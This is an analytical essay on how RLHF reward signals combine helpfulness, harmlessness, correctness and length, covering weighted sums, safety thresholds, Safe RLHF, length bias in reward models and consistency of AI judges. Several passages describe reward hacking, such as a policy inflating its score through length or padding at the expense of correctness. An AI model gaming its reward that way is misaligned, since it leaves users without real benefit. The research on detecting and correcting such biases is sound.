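Take two standardised attributes with correlation ρ. One developer gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The covariance of the two totals is 0.32 + 0.68ρ, and each total has a variance of 0.68 + 0.32ρ, so the totals correlate at

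(0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

If the attributes are normally distributed, we can also calculate how often the two developers would put a random pair of responses in the same order:

| Correlation between attributes | Correlation between totals | Same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.943 | 0.98 | 93 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 66 |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 49 |

At −0.5, the developers agree about as often as if one of them had tossed a coin.

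A result by the statistician Samuel Wilks is often cited as a reason not to worry about weights. He showed in 1938 that when a score adds up many positively correlated components, different sets of positive weights give nearly the same ranking. Suppose all components correlate at 0.5, one developer gives half of them four times the weight of the rest, and a second developer swaps the weights of the two halves. The two developers' totals correlate at 0.79 with two components and at 0.97 with twenty.

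The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights often predict outcomes about as well as weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better, because regression also fits the noise in a sample. He argued that it matters most to choose the right variables and to know whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome.

Developers know the direction of each attribute, since more helpfulness and more harmlessness are both good, but Wilks's result depends on positive correlations. Equal weights are not a safe default when two attributes conflict, because the attributes largely cancel out. At a correlation of −1, equal weights would give all responses the same total. Weights therefore make the most difference when attributes conflict, but the correlations don't help developers choose them. Developers need either overall judgments to fit the weights to or a reason to value one attribute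 more.

### One pair of responses under four rules

A weighted sum is only one aggregation rule. Two of Llama 2's answers to the request for roast jokes allow a comparison with others. The first supplies insults and scores 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. The second declines, then offers gentler jokes, and scores 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.91 for safety.

A weighted sum with equal weights gives the gentler answer 0.695 and the insults 0.42. The insults score higher only if helpfulness has more than 80 percent of the weight. The rule is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on the other. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, the gentler answer leads by 0.609 to 0.516, but the insults would overtake it if their helpfulness score were 0.85, even with the same harmlessness score.

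**Safety threshold.** Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. Llama 2's reward is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then rescales the result for training. The insults have a safety score of 0.18, just above the threshold, so they win unless the prompt is tagged.

Under this rule, helpfulness cannot compensate for a safety score below the threshold. Above the threshold, safety has no influence on untagged prompts. The rule can also prefer the wrong response, because it compares one response's safety score directly with another's helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would outrank a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.07. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45 percent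 of the unsafe ones.

**Constraint with a learned multiplier.** Dai and colleagues train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. In the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives, the policy should maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit d. Training pursues this by maximising the average of

r − λ(c − d)

where r is the reward, c the cost and λ the multiplier. When average cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises λ. When average cost is below it, λ falls. Define the cost of our two answers as 0.5 minus the safety score, and set d to zero. The insults win while λ is below 0.25, and the gentler answer wins above that. The ranking of the same two answers can therefore change during training.

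A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, criticise Anthropic for asking which response is less harmful, because both may be unacceptable. Besides comparing responses, Dai and colleagues' annotators labelled each one safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model treats these labels as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero.

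Within a training step, this rule is as compensatory as any weighted sum. Its limit applies only to the average cost, so nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. Dai and colleagues first proposed a limit on the cost of every response but replaced it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each response meets it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists stricter successors, including HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

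**Lexicographic order** compares answers on the first attribute and uses the second only to break ties, as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match. If safety comes first, the gentler answer wins by 0.91 to 0.18, regardless of helpfulness. Applied strictly to continuous scores, the rule gives absurd results, such as ranking a useless refusal with a safety score of 0.91 above an excellent answer with 0.90.

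Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this with gates. They rank correctness first, reasoning quality second and conciseness third, and train specialist models to act as teachers. A response passes the correctness gate if it is correct, and passes a gate for a continuous score if it scores at least the average for responses to the same prompt. The first gate it fails determines which specialist corrects it. A further step removes any part of the correction that would work against higher-priority specialists.

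With two specialists, the resulting model kept all the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality, and 47 percent of the gain in conciseness. With four, it kept about 90 percent of the gains in accuracy and reasoning correctness, compared with about 57 percent for the next-best method. Jang and colleagues didn't test safety. A similar scheme for safety would need a gate for "safe enough".

The results for the pair are:

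| Rule | Insults | Gentler jokes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.695 | Gentler jokes |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0.66 | 0.48 | Insults |
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0.18 | 0.91 | Gentler jokes |
| Safe RLHF, λ = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.52 | Insults |
| Safe RLHF, λ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.89 | Gentler jokes |
| Lexicographic, safety first | 0.18 | 0.91 | Gentler jokes |

Dai and colleagues compared their rule with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but, in GPT-4's judgment, still fell short of the learned multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to much the same trade-off, so the advantage probably lies in finding a good value during training. (After three rounds of Safe RLHF, annotators found 2.45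 percent of test responses harmful, down from 53.08 percent, but each round also brought new data.)

Overall comparisons of this kind depend on how the judge combines helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained policies with five different weightings and plotted helpfulness against harmlessness, which shows the trade-off. It also used an overall score from an AI judge instructed to prioritise harmlessness, and such a judge will favour aggregation rules that also prioritise harmlessness.

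### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach

Suppose a dangerous question has three possible responses:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| General explanation without usable instructions | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For any weights that sum to 1, the general explanation gets a total of 0.45, the full answer's total equals the weight on helpfulness, and the refusal's total equals the weight on harmlessness. One of those weights is always at least 0.5, so the general explanation never wins. It would win under a rule that required at least 0.4 on both attributes, or one that ranked responses by their lower score.

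The result looks different when scores are averaged over a policy's responses. A policy that refused half the time and answered fully the other half would average 0.5 on both attributes, better than one that always gave the general explanation. A weighted sum therefore loses nothing if only averages matter, but few developers would want a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions half the time.

A limit on average harmlessness, like Safe RLHF's, has the same weakness. If the average must be at least 0.45, a policy can answer fully 55 percent of the time and refuse the rest, for an average helpfulness of 0.55, which again beats the general explanation. To favour the middle response, a rule has to evaluate each response's attributes before averaging.

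A weighted sum can produce a lexicographic order when the attribute ranked first has only a few discrete levels. If a response is safe (1) or unsafe (0) and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, the total 2 × safety + helpfulness always ranks safe responses above unsafe ones. Whether a sum lets one attribute compensate for another in practice therefore depends on the range of the scores as well as the weights.

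### How training can lower an attribute with a positive weight

An attribute can get worse during training even though it counts positively towards the score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They prove that for a sufficiently small training step, the change in an attribute's average is proportional to its covariance with the total, measured over the policy's own responses to each prompt. For a weighted sum with weights w_j, that covariance is

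Cov(a_m, total) = Σ w_j Cov(a_m, a_j)

Suppose a reward score weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, and the two attributes each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.5. The covariance of harmlessness with the total is then 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, so raising the total makes the policy more harmful. With weights that sum to 1, training improves harmlessness only if its weight is more than one third.

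In a reflective model where every attribute loads positively on one quality, all the covariances would be positive, and a small step that raised the total would raise every attribute. Interference from such a small step is therefore evidence against a single common cause among the responses the policy currently writes. The covariances can change as the policy changes, so an attribute may improve early in training and get worse later.

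Lu and Jiang tested nine methods of combining three objectives (accuracy, conciseness and clarity) on mathematics problems. The methods included weighted sums and a learned multiplier. With the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one method failed to learn, and the other eight improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same training procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this tradeoff. The method alone is therefore not enough to predict which attributes will improve.

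The paper's method, COVER, raises an attribute's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On one set of problems, accuracy under COVER fell by 0.101 from its peak and ended at 0.435, compared with a fall of 0.149 and a final accuracy of 0.358 under the plain weighted sum. But if the total defines what the developer wants, changing the weights during training also changes the goal. COVER makes more sense if the developer wants every attribute to improve and treats the total as a means to that end.

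### Do the two values share a scale?

Any weighted sum of helpfulness and harmfulness implies an exchange rate, the number of units of helpfulness that make up for one unit of harm. Critics object that no such rate exists because the two scores measure different things, so a response with a helpfulness of 3 and a harmfulness of 2 doesn't have a net value of 1.

One reply draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who distinguishes values that lack a common unit from options that people can't compare. We can say that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better than explaining it, even if we don't know any exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. On this view, developers should ask annotators which response is better overall and train one reward model on the answers.

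Dai and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall preference between responses from their first round. Annotators agreed 61.65 percent of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. A policy trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. When annotators give one overall judgment, each decides privately how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, so the weights again depend on who the annotators were.

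Another reply is that choices can reveal an exchange rate even if the values themselves have none. If annotators consistently accept a small loss of safety for a certain gain in helpfulness, a developer can estimate the rate from their choices, much as economists estimate what people will pay for a shorter commute. This works only where the rate is reasonably stable. It may well be stable for mildly rude jokes, but no improvement in clarity would make up for working bomb instructions, so a limit describes people's judgments about severe harm better than a rate does.

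Setting a limit on cost in Safe RLHF still produces an exchange rate, λ, which is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels out. λ depends on the policy and the prompts as well as on the limit. If a policy learned to answer sensitive questions helpfully without causing harm, λ would fall even though nobody's values had changed. λ is therefore not an estimate of how much harmlessness contributes to the quality of a response.

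## Response length: changing one attribute and watching the score

Longer responses tend to get higher reward scores. Good answers may need more words because they cover more, annotators may like length for its own sake, or the reward model may use length as a shortcut because it is easier to detect than accuracy. Since more correlations can't show which explanation is right, a researcher can lengthen a response without improving its content and score it again to see whether length alone raises the score.

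### One answer and its padded version

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about regular exercise. One names three benefits, to the heart, the muscles and stress levels, in 10 words. The other is padded and takes 41 words to name the same three.

Suppose a reward score is 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × length, with both attributes standardised. Padding an answer by two standard deviations of length then raises its score by 0.4. On the reflective reading, length is a symptom of quality, because answers with more content are usually longer. Padding doesn't change the quality, so the new score is 0.4 too high. On the formative reading, length is one component of the composite that defines quality, so the padded answer is better by 0.4 by definition.

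The rise in the score doesn't show which reading is right. For that, a researcher needs a second indicator of quality, such as people's judgments of the same two answers. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, prove how the two indicators must then behave. If outside influences reach the indicators only through one latent variable, a treatment must change each indicator in proportion to its loading:

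Δ_1 / λ_1 = Δ_2 / λ_2

The PHQ-9, for example, is a depression questionnaire with nine items. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* sets out the reflective reading, in which the answers are effects of depression. A therapy that reduces depression should then improve all nine answers. If a sleeping pill improved only the answer about sleep, the equation would not hold.

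Suppose a single latent variable has a loading of 0.8 for people's ratings and 0.6 for the reward score. If padding acts only through that variable and raises the reward score by 0.3, it must raise people's ratings by 0.4. If their ratings don't change, padding affects the score through something other than what people respond to. This would count against a single latent variable even if one fitted all the correlations in the original data. If both rise in proportion, length plausibly contributes to quality as people judge it, though people and the reward model could also share a bias.

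Bharadwaj and colleagues collected this kind of evidence for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of responses and had three people judge each pair. The models they tested preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time and the list version 89.5 percent of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The strength of a feature correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. If both loadings are positive, the theorem requires the two correlations to have the same sign, so the opposite signs are evidence against a single quality behind both sets of choices. But −0.12 is weak, and both figures are averages over the five features.

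Their padded answer isn't pure padding, either. It recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day, which some readers would find useful, and it mentions cortisol, which is jargon. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed the method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to reduce such side effects. They define the effect of an attribute on a reward score as

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

where y(1) and y(0) are versions of a response that differ only in whether they have the attribute. Language models can write these versions, but they also tend to correct typos and tidy the formatting. The method therefore rewrites each response twice. Suppose a short answer with typos scores 1.0, and a rewrite that lengthens it and fixes the typos scores 1.5. Shortening the rewrite again gives a clean short answer that scores 1.3. The effect of length is 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, and the other 0.3 came from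 the typos.

The proof that this works assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model tends to add details when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one.

### Right and wrong answers, short and long

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) drew early attention to the problem with experiments on three datasets. It concluded that RLHF relies "to a surprising extent" on making responses longer, which raised doubts about how much PPO-trained policies had really improved.

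*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varied correctness and style separately. GPT-4o wrote right and wrong answers to the same prompts, each in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In one example, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66.

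Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine accuracies, which Liu, Yao and colleagues group by which answer is more elaborate in style. The last two columns below convert the accuracies to log-odds to put correctness and style on one scale. The effect of correctness comes from pairs in the same style. The effect of style is half the difference between the log-odds in the first and third columns.

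| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate (%) | Same style (%) | Wrong answer more elaborate (%) | Effect of correctness | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.74 | −0.26 |

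For the Skywork model, which had the highest average accuracy, a more elaborate style raised an answer's score about as much as being correct did. SOLAR favoured plainer answers. These estimates are rough because they come from accuracies averaged over chat, safety, mathematics and code. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the Skywork model chose the right one only 28.4 percent of the time on mathematics and 30.7 percent on code.

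This design doesn't fully separate style from content, because the concise versions are summaries of the detailed ones and leave things out. A summary of a mathematical solution may lack the steps a reader needs to check it. Someone who holds the composite reading could therefore defend giving some weight to detail, but would have to accept that enough detail can make up for a wrong answer.

Giving correctness and verbosity separate scores didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward, NVIDIA's model trained on HelpSteer2, outputs both. If the two scores had measured what they are named for, short and long versions of right and wrong answers would have formed four separate groups on a plot of correctness against verbosity. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a clear separation by correctness only for safety prompts, where one answer refuses and the other gives dangerous information. For mathematics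 and code, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, perhaps mainly because the model failed to detect the errors, which left style as the most visible difference.

### Regressing the score on features

Rewriting responses is laborious, so it is tempting to estimate the effects of many features at once from existing data. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for a small open reward model by OpenAssistant and the 160,800 pairs of responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for two features that the developers intended to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features such as eloquence. The regression was

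r = α_i + Σ β_k t_k + ε

where t_k is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 if it doesn't (sentiment could also be negative). Each pair i has its own constant α_i, so differences between prompts don't affect the estimates. These are some of the coefficients, with those for an earlier version of the model that hadn't yet learned from the Anthropic data:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
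| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The responses and labels are the same in both columns, so the change for harmlessness is convincing evidence that training on the Anthropic data made the model score harmless responses higher.

A single coefficient is harder to interpret. The 0.81 for eloquence is the average difference in score between eloquent and other responses with the same remaining labels, but length isn't among those labels. If eloquent responses are half a standard deviation longer, and each standard deviation of length adds 0.6 points, length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.81. The eloquence label is also unreliable. When Revel and colleagues had two other language models label a sample, their labels for eloquence and sentiment were in some cases uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The −0.38 for coherence compares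 coherent and incoherent responses that are equally helpful and eloquent according to the labels but may differ in other ways, so it doesn't mean that making a response more coherent would lower its score.

Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1 percent of the dataset while preserving the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect on this agreement, but changes in sentiment did. The sample was small and the test measured agreement, not the score, but the result is a reason not to treat the regression coefficient for eloquence as an effect.

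Even a regression with every relevant feature and perfect labels would show only how the model computes its score, not whether the score is reflective or formative.

### Subtracting length

ArmoRM's gating weights are never negative, so they can't cancel out the attribute scores' correlation with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each attribute score r_k with

r_k − λ_k v

where v is the predicted verbosity score. They chose each λ_k so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with v on the UltraFeedback dataset.

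On the reflective reading, this is right only if true quality is itself uncorrelated with verbosity. Suppose instead that quality q and verbosity v, both standardised, correlate at 0.3 because thorough answers take more words, and that the uncorrected score is q + 0.2v. Its covariance with v is 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.5v:

| Score | Covariance with verbosity | Effect of one standard deviation of padding |
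|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected: q + 0.2v | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Correlation removed: q − 0.3v | 0 | −0.3 |
| True quality: q | 0.3 | 0 |

The corrected score does not correlate with verbosity, but it penalises padding more than the original score rewarded it. It also penalises thorough answers for the words they need. Even a score that measured quality perfectly would correlate with verbosity.

If the score is a composite, the subtraction gives verbosity a negative weight. The size of that weight depends on the responses in UltraFeedback, not on anyone's decision about how much a long answer should lose. The correlation can also reappear when a policy starts writing different kinds of responses during training.

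*CoLD* (2025) tries to remove only the 0.2. It covers process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and assumes that correctness and length affect the score by separate paths. The method estimates how the score would change with length if correctness stayed at a reference value, then subtracts that change. This fits the reflective reading better, but it depends on holding correctness fixed, which is difficult when the reward model misses errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects scores after training. Besides length, its list of biases includes the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, and drawing up such a list requires deciding which features have no place in a good answer.

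### Splitting the features into causal and spurious

Other methods try to separate useful from spurious information before the reward model computes a score. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and response. They prove that, under either of two sets of conditions, the useful factors are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to a reversible transformation.

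In the first case, the developer can observe a stand-in for the bias, such as response length. The spurious factors are those that depend on the stand-in, and the useful ones are those independent of it, so completeness counts as spurious if complete answers tend to be longer. The theorem requires the distribution of the spurious factors to vary enough with the stand-in, which must have at least two values, such as "short" and "long". It guarantees that the method recovers the factors independent of length, but these may leave out part of what makes an answer good.

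In the second case, there is no stand-in, but several annotators judge the responses, and each relies on some of the factors. If one relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. These shared factors are identifiable if the responses and the annotators' weights vary enough. They are the useful ones if every annotator relies on all the useful factors and no spurious factor influences everyone.

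This second approach resembles the reflective model and has the same weakness, because if all annotators like long answers, length is one of the factors they share. The method also discards comfort along with the biases if only some annotators care whether an answer is comforting.

Ng and colleagues tested the known-stand-in version of their method on sycophancy and misleading keywords, but not on length. For sycophancy, they trained reward models on data in which "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers, then weakened that link in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary reward model and 49 percent for a model that assigned scores at random.

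*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a reward model that splits a response's internal features into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, and training changes the features so that these predictions fail. This method doesn't require a list of biases. Policies trained with CausalRM reached 74.0 percent accuracy on the main mathematics tests, compared with 67.8 percent for those trained with an ordinary reward model and 72.5 percent for the best alternative.

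CausalRM has no identification theorem, and its training objective gives little reason to expect it to remove a bias that annotators share. If annotators favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so training should keep length in the first part and push it out of the second. Yet the model did well on a similar problem. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training data, then added it equally often to both in the test data. CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while the ordinary reward model lost 11.4. Because the phrase predicted preferences in training, the objective alone doesn't explain this result.

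To check for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematical solutions by length. CausalRM's average score was nearly the same in every group, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. But solutions of different lengths often answer different problems, and the level of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary for each prompt, so differences between the groups may not be due to length. A better test would be to pad the same solutions and see whether their scores change.

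### When length brings something people value

In HelpSteer2, an answer must be complete to get full marks for correctness, and complete answers tend to be longer. Removing all correlation between score and length would therefore also remove some of what annotators meant by correctness. If a user asks for a 500-word summary, a 90-word one is worse because it is too short, so length is one of the components for that prompt.

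List formatting shows that a strong preference isn't necessarily a bias. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred lists 89.5 percent of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of those pairs. People evidently liked lists too, at least for these questions, and a correction that made reward models indifferent to lists would increase the disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the altered response always loses. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but such training data would be wrong wherever people prefer the altered version.

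*One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in recent reward models trained to have no length bias. In one case, the paper's adjustment slightly reduced the overcorrection for long responses but raised the rank correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone who judged bias by correlation alone would conclude that the adjustment had made the model worse.

Developers could get closer to what people value by separately testing how the score changes when they add padding and when they add a relevant fact or a missing step. A good score should rise only when they add the fact or step, unless people also like the padding.

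### The parts can have different effects

Even after a developer has settled how much length should count, a single score can hide which attribute is responsible for an effect. VanderWeele's *Constructed measures and causal inference* makes this argument about social integration, which researchers often measure by adding up marital status, close friendships, community groups and attendance at religious services. In a study of 76,362 nurses, those in the top quarter of such an index had a 21 percent lower rate of coronary heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. But when the researchers examined the components separately, only frequent religious attendance was associated with less heart disease, and the associations for the other three were close to zero.

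This violates the reflective model if we assume that only the latent variable affects health, because each indicator's association with heart disease should then be proportional to its loading. It also violates the formative model if we assume that the components affect health only through social integration, because each component's effect should then be proportional to its weight, and a component with no effect should have no weight. VanderWeele acknowledges that the associations may be confounded and that other outcomes could give a different pattern, but a different pattern would strengthen the case for examining the components separately.

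Even so, VanderWeele interprets the difference in health between people with high and low index scores as an average over the various ways in which people in the study came to have those scores. Choosing the highest-scoring responses from an existing collection is similar because their scores come from the usual mixture of attributes, but training a policy can change that mixture.

Suppose a reward score adds correctness and length, and users benefit only from correctness. Among existing responses, each extra point of score comes, on average, from 0.7 points of correctness and 0.3 of length. A developer would therefore expect a 3-point increase to bring 2.1 units of benefit. But if length is much easier for the policy to increase, the 3 points might come from 0.3 points of correctness and 2.7 of length, and users would get only 0.3 units of benefit.

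VanderWeele is less worried about using a combined measure as an outcome. If people value the components equally, their average is a reasonable index of success, whether or not a single latent variable exists. A reward score with unequal weights can be defended in the same way if the weights match how much the developer values each attribute. In the example, the developer would have to value a point of length as much as a point of correctness.

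VanderWeele also recommends defining the construct before choosing the items, and analysing each item's association with the outcome. For policy training, this would mean tracking correctness and length separately, using measurements that don't come from the reward model. In the example, the developer would then see that 90 percent of the score gain came from length.

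## AI judges that score several criteria

Developers often use an AI judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, to score correctness, style and other attributes separately. The judge can also give an overall verdict in the same reply, which produces data like HelpSteer2's, with ratings of individual attributes alongside an overall rating.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It considers how much each criterion should count for that kind of question, then gives a verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The instructions forbid mixing the criteria or using any others.

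### Does the verdict follow from the criteria?

Feuer and colleagues first checked whether the verdict behaves like a composite of the five criteria. They fitted the regression

verdict = β_0 + Σ β_j f_j + ε

where f_j is the judge's rating on criterion j. A more flexible version with squares and products of the ratings explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more. These are the shares of variance in the verdict that remained unexplained:

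| Judge | Unexplained (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5 |

On the composite reading, this looks like a serious failure. The instructions rule out other criteria, so ζ should be zero and the five ratings should determine the verdict.

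But the regression uses the same weights for all 500 questions, although the judges were told to adapt them to each question. Suppose two criteria are uncorrelated, and a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the questions and entirely on style for the other half. The regression gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and leaves 50 percent of the variance unexplained, even though the judge followed its instructions. Formatting failures also contributed, because Feuer and colleagues counted unreadable ratings as ties, and 13 to 21 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings without reasoning were unreadable. Neither problem seems large enough to account for 90 percent.

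A large unexplained share of the verdict's variance is less damaging on the reflective reading, because the verdict is then a sixth noisy measurement of the same quality as the five ratings. If all six have loadings of 0.8 on that quality and independent errors, the ratings leave 42 percent of the verdict's variance unexplained.

The judges are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and the other two are small open models. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a follow-up with the same four judges, calls GPT-3.5 "relatively old". By comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about current judges, though the statistical questions are the same.

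### Are the criteria distinct?

The other check by Feuer and colleagues uses reflective statistics. They treat the 500 questions as items on a questionnaire and the language models under evaluation as the respondents. For each criterion, Cronbach's alpha is high if models that do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others.

They then test discriminant validity, which is whether measures of different things can be told apart. The heterotrait–monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between items from two different criteria by the average correlation between items from the same criterion. A ratio near 1 means that style ratings, for example, correlate about as strongly with correctness ratings as with each other. A third statistic comes from factor analysis, and the final index averages all three.

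The criteria failed to separate. In one setting, most pairs had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges.

A rubric that fails this check isn't necessarily a faulty composite, because a composite's components may correlate strongly, weakly or not at all. Alpha would be low if models' strengths varied from question to question, even if every verdict were an exact weighted sum of the criteria. High correlations make the criteria largely redundant, as Muñoz warned, but a designer who meant the rubric to measure only one quality should hope for them.

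The two results seem hard to reconcile. If a judge's criteria are nearly interchangeable, why don't they predict its verdict? One possible answer is that the correlations describe whole models and the regression describes single judgments. Suppose 10 percent of the variance in every rating comes from how good the model is overall, and the other 90 percent is noise, independent across questions and criteria. The verdict has the same make-up. Then:

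- Two criteria correlate at 0.10 across single judgments, but at 0.98 across models' averages over 500 questions.
- The five criteria leave 96 percent of the variance in single verdicts unexplained.
- Alpha is 0.98 for every criterion, and the heterotrait–monotrait ratio is 1.

Very noisy judgments of models that differ in overall quality could therefore produce both results. A high alpha would not be reassuring about the judge, since averaging over 500 questions cancels out almost any amount of independent noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha. For instance, a judge that always favours long answers will consistently favour the models that write them.

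### How Elo-style ranking hid the problem

Arena-Hard Auto ranks models by their win rates against a baseline model rather than publishing the raw verdicts. To calculate the win rates, it turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, fits Bradley–Terry scores, which resemble chess Elo ratings, and converts those scores into win rates. When Feuer and colleagues repeated their regression on the results, the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the overall ranking, and 100 percent in the flexible version.

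They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model, which places all models on a single scale even when the judgments are inconsistent, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Averaging probably contributes just as much. In the example above, a model's overall level accounts for a tenth of the variance in single ratings but nearly all of it in averages over 500 questions, so averaged criteria would predict averaged verdicts almost perfectly even without an Elo step.

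Each set also contains only 10 to 12 models. If the regression covered one set at a time, five criteria unrelated to the ranking would still explain about 45 percent of its variance on average, and the flexible version, with 20 terms, could fit any 12 points exactly.

The ranking may still correctly show which model is better on average. But problems arise when a developer uses the same judge to score single responses during training, because those scores aren't averaged over 500 questions.

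### Why would the criteria move together?

The criteria may correlate because good models are good in every respect. In the setting with the correlations above 0.93, the models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022 that often produces barely usable text. A garbled answer is incorrect, incomplete and badly written, so a few models this weak can raise every correlation. Comparing only models of similar ability would remove much of this effect.

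The criteria may also overlap by definition, as correctness and helpfulness did in HelpSteer2. In the Arena-Hard rubric, correctness includes following the user's instructions about style and formatting. The rubric also includes a note that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and the same note for conciseness. A judge that followed both notes would give correctness and conciseness similar ratings for that reason alone.

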